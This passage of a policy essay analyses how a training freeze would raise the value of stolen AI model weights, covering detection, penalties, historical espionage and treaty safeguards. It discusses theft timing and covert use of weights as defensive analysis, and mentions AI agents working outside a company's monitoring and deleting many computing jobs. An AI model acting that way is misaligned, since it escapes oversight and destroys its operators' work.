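With these numbers, the state would run a routine operation in a race but a top-priority one in a freeze, tripling the chance of a theft even if the company's defences stayed the same. The cost to a major intelligence service is probably lower than assumed here because, as RAND notes, such services reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for.

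Current defences seem well below what would reliably stop either kind of operation. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 excludes sophisticated insiders and states using novel techniques from the attackers its protections are meant to stop, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, met the standard of stopping such attackers. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as companies make distillation and other misuse of their services harder, the shift described in the previous section.

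Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. That may be too high, because SL3 is also supposed to stop insiders. In 2025 AI Lab Watch, which follows the companies' safety commitments, objected that Anthropic's security standard made an exception for staff who can request access to systems that process weights. It thought the exception probably covered many employees, and that outsiders could often gain access through an insider.

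Arnold cites a more pessimistic 2025 report from the firm Gladstone AI, which said Chinese intelligence probably already had access to weights and model designs. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. If it is true, p is already high, and a freeze would mostly make China's existing access more valuable.

The companies' plans fall short of SL5. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach SL4 and protect weights even from companies' own chief executives, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to harden its systems substantially by July 2027, but says it can't guarantee how effective this will be against future attackers. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft focuses on buildings, specialised hardware and other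 measures that companies can't add at short notice.

### Time to harden a few fixed models

Arnold points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. In a freeze, defenders would at least still be protecting the same models when the data centres were finished.

Companies would also give up less by protecting their weights during a freeze. AI Lab Watch argues that SL5 would be a heavy burden mainly because it would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind its rivals. In a freeze, no company would be allowed to develop a better frontier model. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, would keep weights in isolated parts of a network and strictly limit how much data could leave. They concede that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, but a company that only runs finished models wouldn't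 have that problem.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* already offers a design for this purpose. It proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, and it accepts fixed software and limited connectivity in exchange for security. Those constraints should be easier to tolerate if the model won't change for years.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a shortage of time is an obstacle to stronger security. In May 2026 it delayed a project on extreme security to put the resources into more general improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security. Most of the effort had gone into measuring lost productivity, and less into physical protection. A freeze would allow more time and make the lost productivity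 matter less.

But a freeze might leave companies with less money for security. Investors who expect no better models may stop funding the companies, and rivals with similar models may cut prices. Any researchers the companies then dismissed would leave with detailed knowledge of how the weights were stored. Executives could also give security less attention, especially if they thought the dangerous part of AI development was over.

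The company that owns the weights would have one new reason to protect them, since it couldn't replace them with a better model. But if a foreign agency used a copy privately, the company might lose no customers, while its government would lose an advantage over a rival. The company therefore has too little commercial reason to pay for protection against states. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially, and a freeze would make that recommendation more urgent.

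Developers would still have to serve existing models to customers over the internet. In 2024, RAND did not think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it said that running commercial models at SL5 needed more research. Anthropic's August report lists the growing number of computing sites, some less secure than others, as one reason protection is getting harder. A freeze wouldn't stop that growth if demand for existing models kept rising.

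Whether a freeze improves security therefore depends heavily on who pays for the improvements. A freeze probably would improve security if there were government funding or rules that bound every company equally. Even then, the improvement may come too late for a short freeze. A 24-month freeze starting in January 2027 would end at about the time the Task Force hopes SL5 will become achievable.

### More years in which to lose the same file

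Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of copying a model (again an illustrative figure). The chance that they have copied it is 19% after two years and 65% after ten. In a race, the model would be better than anything made in China for only about seven months, and the chance of theft in that time would be 6%.

A company faces the same yearly risk in a race, but each new model loses its value to a thief within months. In a freeze, the thief can keep trying for the same model, and a success in the second year may still be worth a lot. A theft on the first day of a 24-month freeze is worth 7.9 times the payoff in a race. If thefts are spread evenly over the freeze, they are worth an average of 131 point-months, or 4.4 times the payoff in a race.

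Steady improvement in security greatly reduces the risk of a breach over long periods. If the companies halved the yearly chance of a breach each year, starting from 10%, the cumulative chance after ten years would be about 19%, the same as after two years with no improvement. More than half of that risk would fall in the first year.

Attackers would also improve during a pause. When labs are racing, an operation that takes several years to prepare makes little sense against a single model, which would be outdated by then, unless the same access will also yield its successors. During a pause, the model would still be worth stealing when the attackers were ready. Assuming a constant yearly risk of theft may therefore be too optimistic if defenders do little with the extra time.

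### Theft before the freeze begins

A state that expects a freeze can act on the higher payoff early by stealing a model during the negotiations and using the copy for as long as the treaty lasts. The companies' defences will be weakest during the negotiations because none of the work described above will be finished.

The expected gain from theft is substantial even when the treaty might fail. Stealing a model three months before a 24-month freeze is worth 146 point-months if the freeze goes ahead and 30 if it doesn't. A thief who gives the freeze a 50% chance of going ahead would expect 88, about three times the ordinary race payoff.

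Stealing earlier is worth much less, because the thief's own models keep improving until training stops. A theft six months before the freeze is worth only 59 point-months. A thief with access to a developer's systems during the talks would therefore do best to wait and take the last model finished before the deadline. If the freeze date is announced, the thief knows how long to wait.

The penalties would probably also be lighter, because the MIRI draft's ban on taking another party's models couldn't bind anyone before the treaty took effect. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is fast enough to do during a negotiation. Companies can't do this yet, and AI Lab Watch thinks that preparing for SL5 in much less than a couple of years would be prohibitively expensive.

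If a state steals the weights in the last weeks before a freeze, it will still have its copy no matter how much the owner improves security over the next two years. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A state that wants the treaty has a reason not to steal model weights, because a scandal could end the talks. That reason is weaker if the state thinks it is unlikely to be caught. For China, though, the prospect of a treaty might be a reason to steal, because its government could more easily accept American companies keeping the better models if it secretly had one of them.

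### How anyone would know

A developer has the best chance of recognising a stolen model if the thief offers it to the public. It could try the secret phrase that Banerjee suggests, or compare the service's answers with those of its own model. The developer can also hide a mark in the weights themselves. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found such marks easy to add and reasonably robust for tracing a copy. Investigators would presumably need the copy to read the mark, and it would be hard to obtain from another country's intelligence service.

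Private use of stolen weights leaves much less evidence. An agency that uses the model to sort intercepted messages offers no public service that investigators could test, and it can run the model on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. The owner still has its copy, so nothing appears to be missing. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which AI agents outside the company's monitoring were working on a sensitive cluster. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. A thief who only copied a file would not cause that kind of damage.

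Even unauthorised use of a company's own service can go unnoticed for a while. In April 2026, people working for Anthropic's contractors gained access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody obtained the weights.

State operations are usually much harder to detect. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident in its proposed rules for advanced AI, but a company can report only the copying it detects.

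A freeze would make some uses of a stolen model easier to detect. A sudden improvement in a country's AI would be unsurprising in a race, but in a freeze it would suggest either a stolen model or secret training. Defenders familiar with the existing models might also recognise one from the traces it left in a cyberattack. However, the thief could attribute the improvement to better tools or permitted post-training, and an agency that kept its results secret wouldn't have to explain anything.

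A victim that recognises its model must also identify the thief, and a copy found in one country may have come from another. A freeze might raise q noticeably for public services and cyber operations, but q would probably stay low for quiet intelligence work, which gains a great deal from a freeze.

### What a thief would risk

In the earlier example with invented costs, suppose the victim has a 20% chance of identifying the thief. The penalty would have to exceed $350 million to deter the routine operation in a race, and about $9 billion to deter the top-priority operation in a freeze. The second penalty is 26 times the first, although the payoff is only 7.9 times as large. The required penalty rises faster than the payoff because it has to offset the payoff minus the cost of the operation.

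A rival in a race risks relatively little by stealing weights. Criminal charges can stop an individual such as Ding, but Arnold observes that they come only after the spy is already inside. A foreign government can protect its own officers from prosecution, and one already under chip controls and sanctions may not be deterred by the threat of more.

A treaty partner such as China has more to lose, because it would risk both the treaty and its supply of American chips. Inspectors would also have reason to demand more intrusive checks, since a stolen frontier model could help a state secretly build a better one. In theory, S could be many times larger than in a race.

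But the leader might not be willing to impose the heaviest penalty, which is abandoning the treaty. Suppose the US government signed a freeze because it believed that further training could kill everyone. Abandoning the treaty over one stolen model would bring back that danger without recovering the weights. A thief who understood this would expect only a protest and perhaps some sanctions. Threats of smaller penalties are more credible, but those penalties may not offset the payoff from theft.

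In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a different kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because every major power knows this, none should attempt such a bid. They argue that the AI powers are already in this situation and that a voluntary pause by industry would not change it.

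The threat of sabotage works much better against large training projects than against stolen weights. A frontier training run needs a huge data centre, which a rival can find and damage, whereas a stolen model can run on a few racks of chips, and the thief can keep spare copies elsewhere. The threat might therefore deter a state from using a stolen model to build a better one, but it would hardly deter the state from using the model as it is.

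Hendrycks and colleagues' plan also treats espionage as a normal part of deterrence, because rivals have to watch each other's projects to know when to intervene. The plan calls for strong protection of weights too, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. A peer state's intelligence service could gain access to a laboratory to check for a dangerous project and then copy a model while it was there. Making every laboratory secure enough to prevent that would also make it harder for rivals to see what was happening inside, unless treaty inspectors could tell them.

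Deterring theft by a major power therefore needs its own policy. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the field's most important need.

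## What earlier test bans and embargoes did to espionage

No state has yet been under a freeze on AI training, so the closest evidence on how one would affect spying comes from older technologies. A nuclear test ban and the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc both cut states off from lawful ways of getting technology they wanted. In both cases spies went after what their governments couldn't lawfully make or buy, but the spying began years before the restriction that later accounts connect with it. This is some evidence that a restriction makes stolen technology more valuable, but much weaker evidence that it causes more theft.

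### Stolen codes and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions. When China signed it that year, China had conducted 45 tests and the United States about 1,030. Weapons designers can make up for some missing tests with computer simulations, but these rely on measurements from real explosions. Because a ban prevents new measurements, a country with few of its own has more reason to want another country's.

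In *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), a US House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox applied this reasoning to China. The committee judged that stolen American codes and test data could reduce China's need for further tests and let it manage with less powerful computers. It expected China to keep trying to steal such codes and data. In a passage that CBS News published, the committee cited the US Department of Energy's view that if China obeyed the test ban, it would need high-performance computers for its weapons more than any other nuclear power.

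In its chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, the committee went further and wrote that the ban had increased China's interest in such computers and codes. It inferred this from what China would need and didn't show that Chinese spies had tried harder since 1996. By its own account, China had begun collecting American weapons secrets about 20 years earlier, after the Cultural Revolution ended in 1976, and had stolen design information on one warhead, the W-70, by the end of that decade. China's interest in the codes could still have grown after the ban, but the committee gave no dates that would show whether it did.

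In *The Cox Committee Report*, a critical assessment from Stanford University, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) doubted that American nuclear computer codes would help China much. The three codes that the committee said China already had were reactor engineering codes available all over the world. Classified weapons codes are tailored to particular warheads and contain figures that hold only for those designs. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes, which would be incomplete and might contain deliberate faults.

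The disagreement is largely about whether codes can replace tests. A test ban makes stolen codes more valuable if they can, but makes anything stolen to develop a new weapon less valuable if designers still need a test before they can trust it. Johnston and colleagues thought tests were still needed and called the test ban the best protection against China's use of stolen designs. They reported that American weapons designers generally thought existing warheads could be maintained without tests, but all agreed that nobody should stockpile a new kind of nuclear explosive without them. The ban therefore plausibly raised the value of codes for maintaining old warheads and lowered the value of designs for new ones. Even the increase for maintenance codes may have been small, because the American codes described American warheads.

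The approach of the test ban may have mattered more than the ban itself. According to the Select Committee, China ran a series of tests from 1992 to 1996 to finish its new, smaller warheads before it signed. The committee thought China could hardly have done this in time without stolen secrets. If so, the deadline made the stolen designs more valuable, because China had few tests left to find and correct its own mistakes.

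Johnston and colleagues objected that the committee had presented no evidence tracing China's warheads to American sources. US intelligence agencies were also more cautious than the committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Spying Systematic, Extensive, Panel Concludes*. They said that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's future weapons development, but that China had more likely used American designs to inform its own work than copied them. There is good evidence of the rush to test before the deadline, but little to show how much the stolen designs contributed to it.

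One earlier theft probably did gain value from the 1996 test ban. In 1985 Peter Lee, a researcher at Los Alamos, gave Chinese weapons scientists classified information about creating tiny fusion explosions with lasers. He pleaded guilty in 1997. Scientists can use the technique to study nuclear explosions, and the committee considered it especially useful to China because China had since agreed to give up full-scale tests. Nobody in 1985 could have counted on the ban, so it can't have motivated the theft. A model stolen before an unexpected training freeze would gain value in the same way.

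### A test ban compared with a training freeze

Both kinds of ban leave existing products in use while making better ones hard or impossible to develop legally. They differ most in what a thief must do after the theft.

| | Nuclear test ban | Training freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited activity | Nuclear explosions | Training beyond the existing frontier |
| What stays in use | Existing warheads | Existing models |
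| What a thief can take | Designs, test data and codes | A finished model |
| What the thief must still do | Develop and build the weapon, and probably test it | Find suitable chips and run the model |
| Signs of use that others might detect | Seismic waves from a test | Often none |

A test ban makes existing test data more valuable to anyone who has too little of it, because nobody may produce more. A freeze on training does the same for model weights. But the protection that Johnston and colleagues saw in the test ban does not extend to weights. A stolen warhead design is useful only to someone who can build the warhead, and the ban prohibits the tests needed to trust it. A stolen model is already trained, so the thief can use it without further training.

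Stolen training methods resemble stolen warhead designs much more closely than stolen model weights do, because a state that obeyed a freeze could hardly use the methods. Weapon simulation codes fall somewhere between warhead designs and model weights. A thief can run the codes immediately, but their results only help someone who is designing or maintaining a weapon, whereas a language model can translate documents or write software by itself.

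A state that tested a stolen weapon design with more than a very small explosion would also risk detection, whereas private use of a stolen model produces no comparable signal. Johnston and colleagues cite an international monitoring centre that recorded no seismic activity at China's test site from its last test in 1996 to the end of 1998, though the committee suspected that China might still be conducting very small tests underground.

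A delay before stolen technology can be used would lower the payoff from theft, but a freeze would then raise that payoff by a larger factor. Suppose that engineers needed three months to get a stolen model working but could use their own models immediately. By the earlier calculation, the payoff in a race would fall from 30 point-months to about 10, because the thief's own models would have closed much of the gap. In a 24-month freeze, it would fall only from 233 to about 207, so the freeze would multiply the payoff by 21 instead of 7.9. A halt in progress should therefore raise the payoff from theft by the largest factor for technologies that take time to copy, as long as the halt doesn't also prohibit the work of copying them. The factor is smaller for weights, but they are worth more to a thief with or without a freeze.

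### What Soviet collectors went after

During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The best evidence of how Soviet collectors responded comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) recounts that he photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents on the collection of Western technology. Gus Weiss had worked on the subject as an official of the US National Security Council.

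Soviet collectors concentrated on things their government couldn't freely buy. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) drew on the Farewell papers to examine the acquisitions that Soviet officials had judged most significant for military research. About 76% of them were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise under Western control. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the Soviet Union spent scarce foreign currency on uncontrolled technology and used its intelligence services to obtain controlled and classified items.

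This doesn't show that the controls made those items more attractive. Western governments restricted technology because it had military uses, and Soviet officials would have wanted it for the same reason. Some of it, such as classified weapons research, would not have been for sale even without an embargo.

Comparing periods of looser and tighter controls offers a better test. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reports a panel's finding that about 70% of the items the Soviet Union acquired from 1976 to 1980 were subject to export controls. The share was apparently much the same from 1981 to 1985, when the controls were tighter. If tighter controls had pushed collectors towards restricted goods, the share should have risen. However, Soviet officials expected to fully satisfy more than 5,000 collection requests in the later period, up from about 3,500. Tighter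 controls may have caused some of that increase, but a growing military research programme could explain it just as well.

The timing also doesn't clearly show that export controls caused the espionage. The KGB set up Directorate T, its department for Western technology, in 1970 (Oleson, *Farewell Dossier*, 2024). That was four years before President Nixon placed limits on computer exports, which the columnist William Safire said prompted the KGB's collection campaign (Taipei Times, 2004). CoCom's embargo was older still, so the department may have been a response to earlier controls. According to Weiss, the collection effort was also especially large in the 1970s, when relations improved and Soviet leaders saw this as a way to obtain Western technology. More contact may have created opportunities for both trade and theft.

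The Soviet records list prices for some items. Officials set aside about $1.4 billion a year in the late 1970s for individual pieces of equipment and documents, including more than $500,000 for selected research on American missile defence. Prices for the same item before and after a restriction would show whether the restriction had raised its value to the collectors, but the published examples are for different items.

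Much of what the collectors obtained was hard to use. The National Academies panel thought that copying a product was generally unproductive for technologies such as advanced computer chips, because success depended more on manufacturing skill than on having an example. Even American companies needed considerable time to reproduce their own products in foreign factories, although they knew every detail of the process. The exceptions included a few machines that could make large quantities of other equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. A stolen model is more like one of those grinders than a computer chip, because a single copy can do a great deal of work. The thief can also duplicate it at almost no cost.

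Soviet collectors' interest in restricted goods is the part of this case most likely to carry over to a training pause, which would also close lawful routes to better technology. The main difference is that Western technology kept advancing during the embargo. Pentagon analysts warned that if Soviet technology failed to keep pace, "today's adequacy will be tomorrow's obsolescence." The panel estimated that, despite the huge collection effort, Soviet dual-use technology was five to ten years behind the West and not catching up. It suggested that relying on stolen technology may even have prolonged the lag.

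The Pentagon's analysts, however, thought the Soviet Union had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies. The panel also warned that Soviet collectors had reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors, so the Soviet figures may be inflated. Either way, the Soviet Union was stealing from countries that kept improving their technology, so its experience is a better guide to theft during an AI race than during a pause.

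### What East German industry gained

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured how stolen technology affected East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's. They took records of the information that informants supplied to East Germany's foreign intelligence service from 1970 to 1989 and sorted it by industrial sector. They then compared it with changes in the gap between the two countries' total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

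The gap narrowed in sectors that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without industrial espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. The result held when they accounted for other ways technology could have reached East Germany. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because the intelligence service chose which sectors to spy on and may have favoured those likely to improve anyway.

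The embargo was in force throughout the period, so the overall estimate can't show how much the embargo added to the value of theft. The estimate does show that a state can gain from espionage even when the country it steals from keeps advancing. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. That finding probably applies to AI too, because one file can contain a whole frontier model.

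East Germany gained most from espionage in sectors that were already closer to the West German frontier, probably because factories in those sectors had the equipment and skilled staff to turn stolen documents into better products. Equipment and skilled staff should also matter to a state that uses a stolen model for AI research, but much less to a state that only wants to run the model. A ministry can ask a stolen model questions without knowing how it was trained, whereas East German engineers had to understand a stolen process before they could use it. A state far behind in AI could therefore gain more from stolen weights than a backward East German industry could from stolen blueprints, provided it had enough chips to run the model.

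## Designing a pause that rewards theft less

A state deciding whether to steal model weights compares the payoff and its chance of success with the cost, the risk of discovery and the penalty. The terms of a pause can affect all of these. The most promising measure would let owners run their strongest closed models only after inspectors verify that the weights are well protected. The MIRI draft has no such rule, and its inspection provisions would give foreign officials new chances to copy weights.

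### Security first

The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the protection of existing weights almost entirely to their owners. Articles VII to XIII cover chip use, research, intelligence gathering, disputes, protective action and the testing of models, but none of them requires a party to guard the models it already has. Neither does Appendix C, which sketches a six-stage path to the treaty. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and health care, but the list of infrastructure doesn't mention AI companies.

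Two other appendices come closer. Appendix B recommends better security for AI projects, but only as a step governments could start on now, and mainly against terrorists and rogue states. Appendix D would require monitored data centres to install physical security against unauthorised access and chip removal, which would also give the weights inside some protection. The security provisions in the articles themselves mostly require inspectors and the treaty's technical body to protect what they learn.

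Other work from MIRI gives weight security more importance. Barnett and colleagues list verified weight security among the measures a halt might need, and think it would take significant effort to implement. Scher and Thiergart want work on it to start early, partly because it would help inspectors. If a model's weights can't leave a data centre, inspectors who monitor that data centre can see every use of the model.

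Under the simplest rule, the treaty would take effect only once every party had secured its weights. But a reluctant party could then delay the freeze by neglecting its security, and even willing parties might need until 2028 or 2029 to reach RAND's highest security level. At the current pace, two more years of training would add 29 index points. The freeze would then protect much more capable models, and it might come too late for those who want to stop before developers have trained a dangerous one, as Scher and colleagues do.

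A better rule would start the freeze at once and require owners to keep their strongest models offline until inspectors had approved each model's protection. This would reduce a thief's chance of success in the first weeks, when a theft is worth most. Owners would also lose revenue every day they waited, which would give them a commercial reason to pay for security that they otherwise lack. However, customers might lose access to the best models for a year or more. Governments could limit this disruption by applying the rule only to models much more capable than the best open-weight ones. This rule is inferred from the incentives, not taken from a named author's proposal.

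Owners could also meet the condition in steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies could make some improvements relatively quickly with coordinated effort, although several have made no public security commitments. Outside auditors would have to check the work. *AI Security Priorities* recommends audits that test what a company has installed, not just review its documents. Three of its authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments.

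The treaty could also limit the number of sites that hold a copy of a model. The draft requires parties to gather their chips in declared facilities and lets the technical body demand fewer facilities, but it doesn't say how many may store a given model. If each site had a 1% chance a year of having its copy stolen (an invented figure), the combined risk would be about 10% for ten sites and 2% for two. With fewer sites, owners would have less capacity, and outages would be more serious.

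### Locking weights into hardware

A more ambitious approach would put the weights in a sealed device that nobody could open without destroying its contents. *AI Security Priorities* calls this a secure weight module. It would store and run the model inside, and output only the model's answers. Outsiders could check that a device was genuine before an owner loaded a model onto it, so the device could also help states verify each other's promises. A working version is probably several years away, since security firms expect to need 18 months to four years just to make hardware that resists tampering by states. Even then, a customer could use the answers for distillation.

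*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about current hardware. It cites DistilLock, a system that lets customers distil a company's model on their own devices without seeing its weights. It also argues for hardware that prevents covert copying when a model moves between machines. But it is much harder to keep weights from a state with the chip in its own laboratory than from an ordinary customer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

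Better hardware is also now expected later than it once was. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected them to take two to five more years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs that erase their secrets when someone tampers with them, but also cites a judgement that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative". A pause that began soon would have to rely on guards and isolated networks, though secure hardware might offer protection in the later years of a long pause.

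### What inspectors could carry away

The American and Chinese inspectors who approve training runs above 10^22 FLOP would work inside the training facility. The technical body could also ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the finished model. Most of these copies would be poor targets for theft, because new models under the cap would be weaker than existing frontier models.

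Post-training is the exception, because further training of an older model counts as a training run. If an American company used more than 10^22 FLOP to update its best pre-treaty model, the technical body could ask for a copy of the result, which would be a frontier model. The company could avoid the request by keeping its updates small, but a treaty shouldn't make owners choose between openness and security.

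The draft is also unclear about who could see the copy. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Article XIII's rule against access without the owner's consent presumably takes priority for weights, but the treaty should say so. It could also keep checkpoints at the owner's site and have officials test them there, since Article XIII already allows tests in monitored data centres. But the technical body would then depend more on the owner's cooperation.

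Scher and colleagues include several other safeguards. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. They see training data only under supervision, and each access is recorded. In sensitive facilities, automated monitoring can replace some visits by foreigners. When one state demands an inspection of a suspected site in another, both must approve the team. These rules would make casual copying difficult, but an intelligence officer posing as an inspector could still learn the building's layout and staff routines.

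Article VII also creates a theft risk, because it lets the technical body rerun a declared job to confirm that the chips did what their owner said. If the job was running a closed model, the checker would need the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, but call such infrastructure "a tall order". A neutral site that held every country's best models would also be a more attractive target than any one country's site. Rerunning jobs on a sealed group of chips at each owner's site would be safer.

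Article IX of the draft treaty allows American and Chinese auditors to work inside selected organisations, including former AI research organisations, and has the two countries interview researchers. An interviewer could use this access to look for people willing to spy. The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee the interview, and the treaty could require this, but researchers might then be less candid about secret work their government had ordered.

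The draft's treatment of cyber operations is harder to repair. Article X lets parties verify compliance by "national technical means", which it defines to include cyber capabilities as well as satellites. Parties must not interfere with one another's means or deliberately conceal things from them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this language partly from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A satellite can photograph a missile silo without acquiring the missile, but an intruder who enters a network to look for illegal training might be able to copy a model.

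The draft requires these operations to respect international law and serve to check compliance, so it doesn't permit theft. But a thief caught inside a network could claim to be verifying the treaty, and a state might describe another's stronger defences as interference. Either claim would weaken any penalty. The treaty could remove protection from cyber operations against systems that hold weights. The intelligence services that have to find secret projects would probably object, because they would lose a source of warning.

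*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks whether security might be harmful because it restricts what other countries can see. Security and transparency conflict less if inspectors examine chips and network traffic but not the weights. The draft allows limits on data flow that would hinder large training runs, and these limits would also slow a theft. A connection of 100 kilobytes a second could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, but would need 116 days to carry a model of 1,000 gigabytes. A compressed copy would take less time, so guards would still have to watch for unusual traffic. The limit would also make some services, such as video, impractical.

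Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and accept that risk to avoid a race to superintelligence. This is reasonable for most commercial secrets, but leaked weights are a more serious problem because they could also help a state break the treaty. Governments will decide how much access to allow largely on grounds of sovereignty, which technical studies may leave aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, explicitly doesn't assess sovereignty concerns.

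### Sealing, deleting or sharing the best models

Naval disarmament offers a precedent for giving up the strongest existing weapons. The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and named dozens of capital ships that its members had to scrap. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty to defend a training cap below the current frontier. They don't propose deleting models, but an AI treaty could follow the precedent further by requiring it.

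If a leader deleted every model better than its rival's, there would be nothing left worth stealing. But the leader couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy, the way it could prove it had scrapped a ship by letting foreign observers watch. And if someone had already stolen the model, deletion would leave the thief with the best model in the world, so a leader that suspected a theft would refuse to delete anything.

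Sealing the models would be safer. The owner could keep the weights encrypted and offline, with a key that could be used only if several parties agreed. This would lower the thief's chance of success, not the payoff, but the leader could bring a model back if a rival broke the treaty. Companies would want compensation, and defenders would lose a useful tool for finding flaws in software. These drawbacks are smallest for unreleased models, which have no customers depending on them and are also the most worth stealing.

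The leader could reduce the payoff directly by letting treaty partners use its best models under supervision, without giving them the weights. If China could lawfully use an American model halfway between its own best and the frontier, a theft on the first day of a 24-month freeze would be worth about 124 point-months to China instead of 233. Access to the frontier model itself would reduce that value to almost nothing, at least for work that China didn't mind the Americans seeing.

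A hospital or a car maker might accept supervision, but an intelligence agency wouldn't send intercepted messages to a rival's data centre. Shared access would therefore remove much of the economic reason to steal weights but leave most of the military one. A neutral host could offer more privacy, but then nobody could easily check for misuse. Wider access would also allow some distillation, though the training limits would restrict it.

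Opposition would be strongest in the leading country, since sharing would give away much of the lead that Amodei wants democracies to keep. MIRI would offer members access to chips, which is a smaller concession. Appendix C goes a little further and would pool resources so that countries would not need fully independent AI programmes. As with chips, the leader could withdraw access to models from a state caught stealing.

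### Making a stolen copy less useful

The treaty could allow declared data centres to run only registered models, to keep stolen ones out. The register would record who trained each model and a digital fingerprint of its weights, but wouldn't have to contain the weights. A thief could alter the copy to change its fingerprint, but the altered copy would be unregistered, and the thief would have to explain where it came from. Operators would have to register every customised version of every model, which would be a lot of work, and many customers would object to outsiders knowing what they run.

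A register would push thieves towards small, hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues say the monitoring threshold of 16 H100s might have to fall to eight. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a trillion weights at one byte each, though a more compressed copy might fit. The draft treaty counts memory separately from speed, so it could lower the memory limit without changing the speed limit. But clusters below 100 chips are already hard to find, and a lower limit would add many more to look for.

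Developers might also build protection into the models themselves. Barnett and colleagues mention models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy hard to use, and models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous abilities, which would make a stolen copy harder to improve. By their assessment, neither has a working prototype, so a treaty can't depend on these protections.

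Inspectors would find it much harder to control what a model is used for. Scher and colleagues think it is far easier to detect the training of a new model than to show that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research. The *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* scenario suggests that limits on chips would matter more if future models needed much more computation to run.

### A stolen model as the start of a breakout

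Stolen weights would be most dangerous as the basis for a better model. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about two months, and 1,000 H100s about 16 years. They think intelligence services could probably find a secret data centre of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one of 1,000. A state with only a small hidden cluster therefore couldn't train a frontier model from scratch.

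A thief with 1,000 chips could post-train a stolen model up to the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP in just over a day, and reach ten times that limit in 12 days. Even with 16 chips, reaching the limit would take only about 73 days. Not all of this computation would produce useful improvements, but the theft could still make a serious threat of a cluster that was previously too small to matter.

A pause makes stolen weights less useful for a breakout if it begins early, while the frontier is still well below a dangerous level of ability. The theft adds less when the thief already has a good model to start from. China could start from its own, which is about 8.5 points below the stolen one, and other states could start from an open-weight model. Those points matter less the further the frontier is from the dangerous level. If that level is ten points above the frontier, stealing the best American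 model would save China nearly half the distance. If it is 100 points above, the theft would save only about 8%.

MIRI warns that if states learn of a secret project and aren't sure they can stop it, they may leave the agreement and race as well. A confirmed theft could have a similar effect even if the thief wanted the model only for intelligence work, because other countries might not wait to find out what the thief was doing.

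Destroying AI chips and closing the factories that make them would be the most thorough defence. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needs to develop superintelligence. They reject the option because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI and because they expect monitoring to work well enough. That confidence is harder to justify if a breakout could start from stolen weights on 1,000 hidden chips.

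### How long, and in what form

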